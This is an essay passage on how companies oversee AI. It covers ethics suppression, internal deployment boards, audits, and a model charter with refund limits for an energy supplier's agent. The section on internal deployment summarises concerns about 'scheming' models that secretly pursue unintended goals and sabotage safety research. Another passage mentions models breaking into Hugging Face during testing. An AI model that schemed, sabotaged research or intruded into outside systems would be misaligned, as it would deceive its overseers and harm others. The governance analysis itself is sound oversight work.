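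Different businesses within a company can interpret the same rule differently. Human oversight might mean that a doctor checks every image in one business and that a manager reads a monthly report in another. Both could claim to follow the rule, and an auditor would struggle to compare them. A single detailed procedure would be easier to audit but might suit neither business. Headquarters could instead set the few things that must be the same everywhere, such as the definition of a high-risk use and the questions every team has to answer, and leave the rest to each business.

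Mökander and Floridi studied one company that had volunteered for its audit, so their findings may not apply to a company that resists one. Auditors who look at processes also cannot tell whether patients are better off. But the finding that management was the hard part is believable, partly because Hadley and colleagues heard something similar from practitioners who wanted AI reviews to fit into existing institutions.

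### Ethics suppression

Frimpong compares four AI companies, relying on public secondary sources, and calls it "ethics suppression" when a company's ethics reviewers remain but have lost their influence over decisions. This differs from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly to protect its reputation. A company that is sincere about its principles can still stop listening to its reviewers when a competitor speeds up.

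Frimpong describes several ways this can happen. Reviewers may be unable to take an objection to anyone who could act on it. Faster development may leave them no time for proper discussion. Responsibility may be spread so thinly among engineers, lawyers and policy staff that nobody can settle a dispute. The proposed remedies include minimum testing periods, pauses, and protected time for unresolved objections.

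The evidence for the general theory is weak. Frimpong chose the companies partly because they had already had public disputes, so the sample was unlikely to include a company whose reviewers kept their influence. Conflict was less visible at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI, but Frimpong still treats Microsoft as evidence that mature governance does not remove the risk. The theory is difficult to disprove if both conflict and its near absence count as support. Protected time is still worth keeping, because a charter can guarantee reviewers a fixed number of days at little cost.

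### A board that approves internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes an oversight board for when a developer's own staff start using a new model. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

They are concerned about two dangers. One is "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a model could sabotage the research that staff give it, including safety research on its successors. The other is that a company with a far more capable model than anyone else's could gain great economic or political power before outsiders noticed.

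The proposal divides the work between a team of employees and a separate, more senior board:

1. Before staff get access, the team tests the model with help from outside specialists and applies the safeguards that the company has promised for the dangers it finds.
2. The team sends the board a report on the tests and safeguards, and a description of what the model can do.
3. The board asks for more tests if it needs them, then decides whether staff may use the model.
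4. If it approves, the board writes a usage policy that specifies who may use the model and for what.
5. The team opens access and enforces the limits by technical means.
6. The board informs the staff who have access and, where appropriate, government agencies. The team keeps testing the model, and the board keeps checking that people follow the policy.

A usage policy might give security researchers full access to a model and sales staff none. It would also cover AI systems as users, since one model may soon be the main user of another. The company could limit how much critical code a model writes by itself and require a person to review that code. The board would enforce these rules with usage logs, alerts for unusual access and automatic lockouts.

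Because the same board grants approval and writes the policy, it can approve a model for checking software but not for training its successor. An ordinary release committee can often only approve or reject a model. But the board later has to judge whether its own policy was sensible, which is a reason to have someone else audit it.

Stix and colleagues would prefer a board of outside experts, who have fewer conflicts of interest. If models became a matter of national security, government officials could serve on the board instead, and staff might need security clearance.

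They concede that an outside board can still fail if someone else has the power to dissolve or overrule it, and they cite what happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023. They also accept that human decision-makers are slow and that testing a model before use is imperfect, but they defend such testing mainly because the alternative is to wait until something goes wrong. They leave the details of the board's powers to later research and acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their models. To limit the burden, the proposal covers only highly advanced systems and applies extra safeguards only when tests reveal certain warning signs.

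Stix and colleagues suggest that the board could review usage daily, but part-time outsiders cannot realistically do that. Staff would also have to wait for a model while a competitor's staff were already using theirs. A board that reads two reports and orders further tests would need longer than the day Anthropic set aside to check Claude Mythos Preview.

Even a review triggered by test results could come too late. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time, so a board waiting for the results might have learned of the danger from the intrusion. The board's mandate would need to cover the tests themselves whenever a model could reach systems outside the company.

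### An internal audit of the board itself

Internal auditors can check whether a company's oversight board works. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three things an audit may assess: whether staff followed the procedure, whether the safeguards work, and whether the company judged the risks correctly. Few developers promise to check even the first. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, but got only 50% because it was unclear whether its auditors would look beyond procedure.

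At the energy supplier, the auditors could start with the year's log of changes to the chatbot, decide for themselves which changes should have gone to the board, and draw 20 of these at random. If staff had failed to refer one in ten of those changes, the sample would have about an 88% chance of including at least one missed referral. For changes that did reach the board, the auditors could compare what the testers wrote with what the board members received.

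The auditors also check whether the conditions the board imposed were still in force three months later. Then they read customers' complaints and check whether the board considered those problems before approving the product. This last step is the most useful because a board can follow every procedure and still miss important risks.

The main difficulty is that few auditors can judge tests of a language model. AstraZeneca's arrangement, in which an outside firm does the specialised work and the internal department coordinates it, is a reasonable solution, but the company pays for both. The audit also takes time from the people who run the safety tests. A small company might settle for one outside reviewer for a week each year.

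Mökander and Floridi found outcomes hard to measure even with a year of access. Stelling and colleagues concede that their scoring cannot detect whether a company that promises outside audits then chooses auditors without enough skill or independence. The same could happen with an internal department. Directors may then be reassured by a clean report from people who checked only that the meetings took place.

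### A model charter

The charter below is for the energy supplier, whose chatbot has become an agent that can grant refunds. All the figures are invented.

> **1. Scope.** The board oversees every automated system that answers customers or acts on their accounts, whether the company built it or bought it. The board may consider any serious harm to customers or anyone else the system affects. **2. Triggers.** The product manager must refer a system to the board before anyone outside the company first receives its output, and before it gains a new tool, permission, underlying model or group of customers. Ten smaller changes since the last review also require a referral. Any employee may refer any matter. If it is unclear whether a referral is required, the head of compliance decides within one working day. **3. Authority.** A change that requires a referral waits for the board's approval, and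 silence does not count as approval. The board decides within ten working days, and its chair may clear minor changes within two. The chief executive may overrule the board in writing, but must send the directors the board's full objection and the reasons for overruling it two working days before the change takes effect. The product manager may reduce a system's powers at any time without approval. Only the directors may amend this charter or remove a member. **4. Information.** Members receive full test results. They may read complaints, incident reports and conversations without customers' names, and may question any employee without a manager present. Each member has one paid day a week for this work. The board may spend £50,000 a year on outside tests. **5. Monitoring.** The finance department checks each day's refunds against billing records. If it finds six or more mistakes in one day,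 or if a system acts outside its permissions, the duty manager suspends that system's power to make payments within an hour. Only the board may restore it. The product manager reports errors, complaints and reversed decisions to the board every month. **6. Review dates.** Every approval expires after six months. A system without a current approval may answer questions but may not act on accounts. Each year internal audit tests how well this charter works and reports to the directors. The board's duty ends when the company has withdrawn the system and either deleted its stored conversations or made another department responsible for them.

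The scope avoids the term "AI", so nobody can avoid review by arguing that a system doesn't count as AI. It also covers bought systems, which matters because the supplier did not build the language model. But it also covers some very simple software, such as a telephone menu that lets customers change their payment date, so the chair will spend time clearing harmless cases. The open-ended reference to serious harm lets members raise a danger that nobody foresaw, but it also means the product team cannot know in advance every concern it will have to answer.

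Two people would usually agree on whether one of these triggers had occurred. The first trigger would have covered Microsoft's test of Bing in India. The rule about ten smaller changes covers updates that look trivial one at a time. The trigger for a change of underlying model is the weakest, because the vendor may alter the model without telling anyone. The company therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to give notice, which a small customer may not be able to get.

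The charter treats silence as a refusal because a team could otherwise win approval by sending the board more material than it can read in ten days. But this rule also means a badly organised board can hold up the product by failing to meet. An outside board with a binding contract, one of the designs that Schuett, Reuel and Carlier considered, would be more independent but hard to justify for refunds on energy bills.

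The chief executive's power to overrule the board is a compromise. The directors could hold that power instead, but they meet too rarely to settle disputes about a chatbot. The two days' notice gives them a chance to intervene and ensures that they read the objection in the board's own words. A determined chief executive could still overrule the board every month for years by writing two paragraphs each time, unless the directors cared enough to object.

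Members may read conversations to see how customers use the agent, but this intrudes on their privacy, since a message about a divorce and unpaid bills may identify its writer even without a name. The company should tell customers that reviewers may read their messages, and some will probably say less as a result.

Suppose the agent grants 300 refunds a day and normally gets one in 200 wrong, or 1.5 a day on average. With a limit of six mistakes a day, chance alone would make the company suspend refunds on fewer than two days a year. With a limit of four, this would happen about twice a month. But a real problem would take longer to detect with the higher limit. If the error rate rose to one in 50, the company would have about an 85% chance of detecting it on the first day with a limit of four, but only about 55% with a limit of six. The delay seems acceptable when each refund is small. An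 agent that could disconnect a customer's heating would need a much lower limit, perhaps a single mistake.

A popular product's powers lapse on the expiry date unless the board renews them, so nobody has to be brave enough to stop it. If the board misses a renewal, employees must process 300 refunds a day by hand, so the company has to keep enough trained people. Renewals may also become a formality. The yearly audit is meant to catch this, but it can do so only if the auditors read some of the renewals instead of just counting them.

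### Evasion and cover

Critics of precise mandates argue that they show people which limits to stay under. A team that knows the limit is ten small changes can bundle forty edits into nine releases. The model charter has a worse gap, because a product manager could claim that raising the agent's refund limit from £50 to £500 is not a new permission. Stelling and colleagues also report an argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, as people work to satisfy the rule and stop thinking about the danger.

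This objection is sound, but people can evade vague mandates more easily than precise ones. A manager who decides that a change is not "significant" leaves no record, whereas an auditor would easily notice nine unusually large releases in a row. A charter can also combine precise triggers with room for judgement. Under the model charter, any employee could refer the £500 limit to the board, and the head of compliance could rule that it needs approval. The directors could then add refund limits to the list. A company should expect to make several such amendments in the first year.

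A harder objection to answer is that boards lend cover to decisions management has already made. Google, for example, satisfied its own rule on language models by reviewing Bard before launching it. A board with the power to approve can provide even better cover than an advisory one, since executives can tell customers and courts that the board consented. Members who joined to prevent harm may find that their names mainly help sell the product.

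Dates are a better test of this than the number of refusals. A board that refuses nothing may be a rubber stamp, or teams may have improved their proposals because they expected hard questions. For each approval, auditors can compare the day the matter reached the board with the day management committed itself, for example by signing a contract, booking advertising or announcing a launch. If most referrals came after the commitment, the board was reviewing decisions that management had already made. Auditors can also compare the first version of each proposal with the approved one to see whether the review changed anything.

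If the answer is no for a year or more, the directors should give the board real influence or close it. Closing it would mean losing some useful records and a place for employees to take their concerns. But the company could no longer point to the board's approval, and the executive who decided to launch the product would have to defend that decision.
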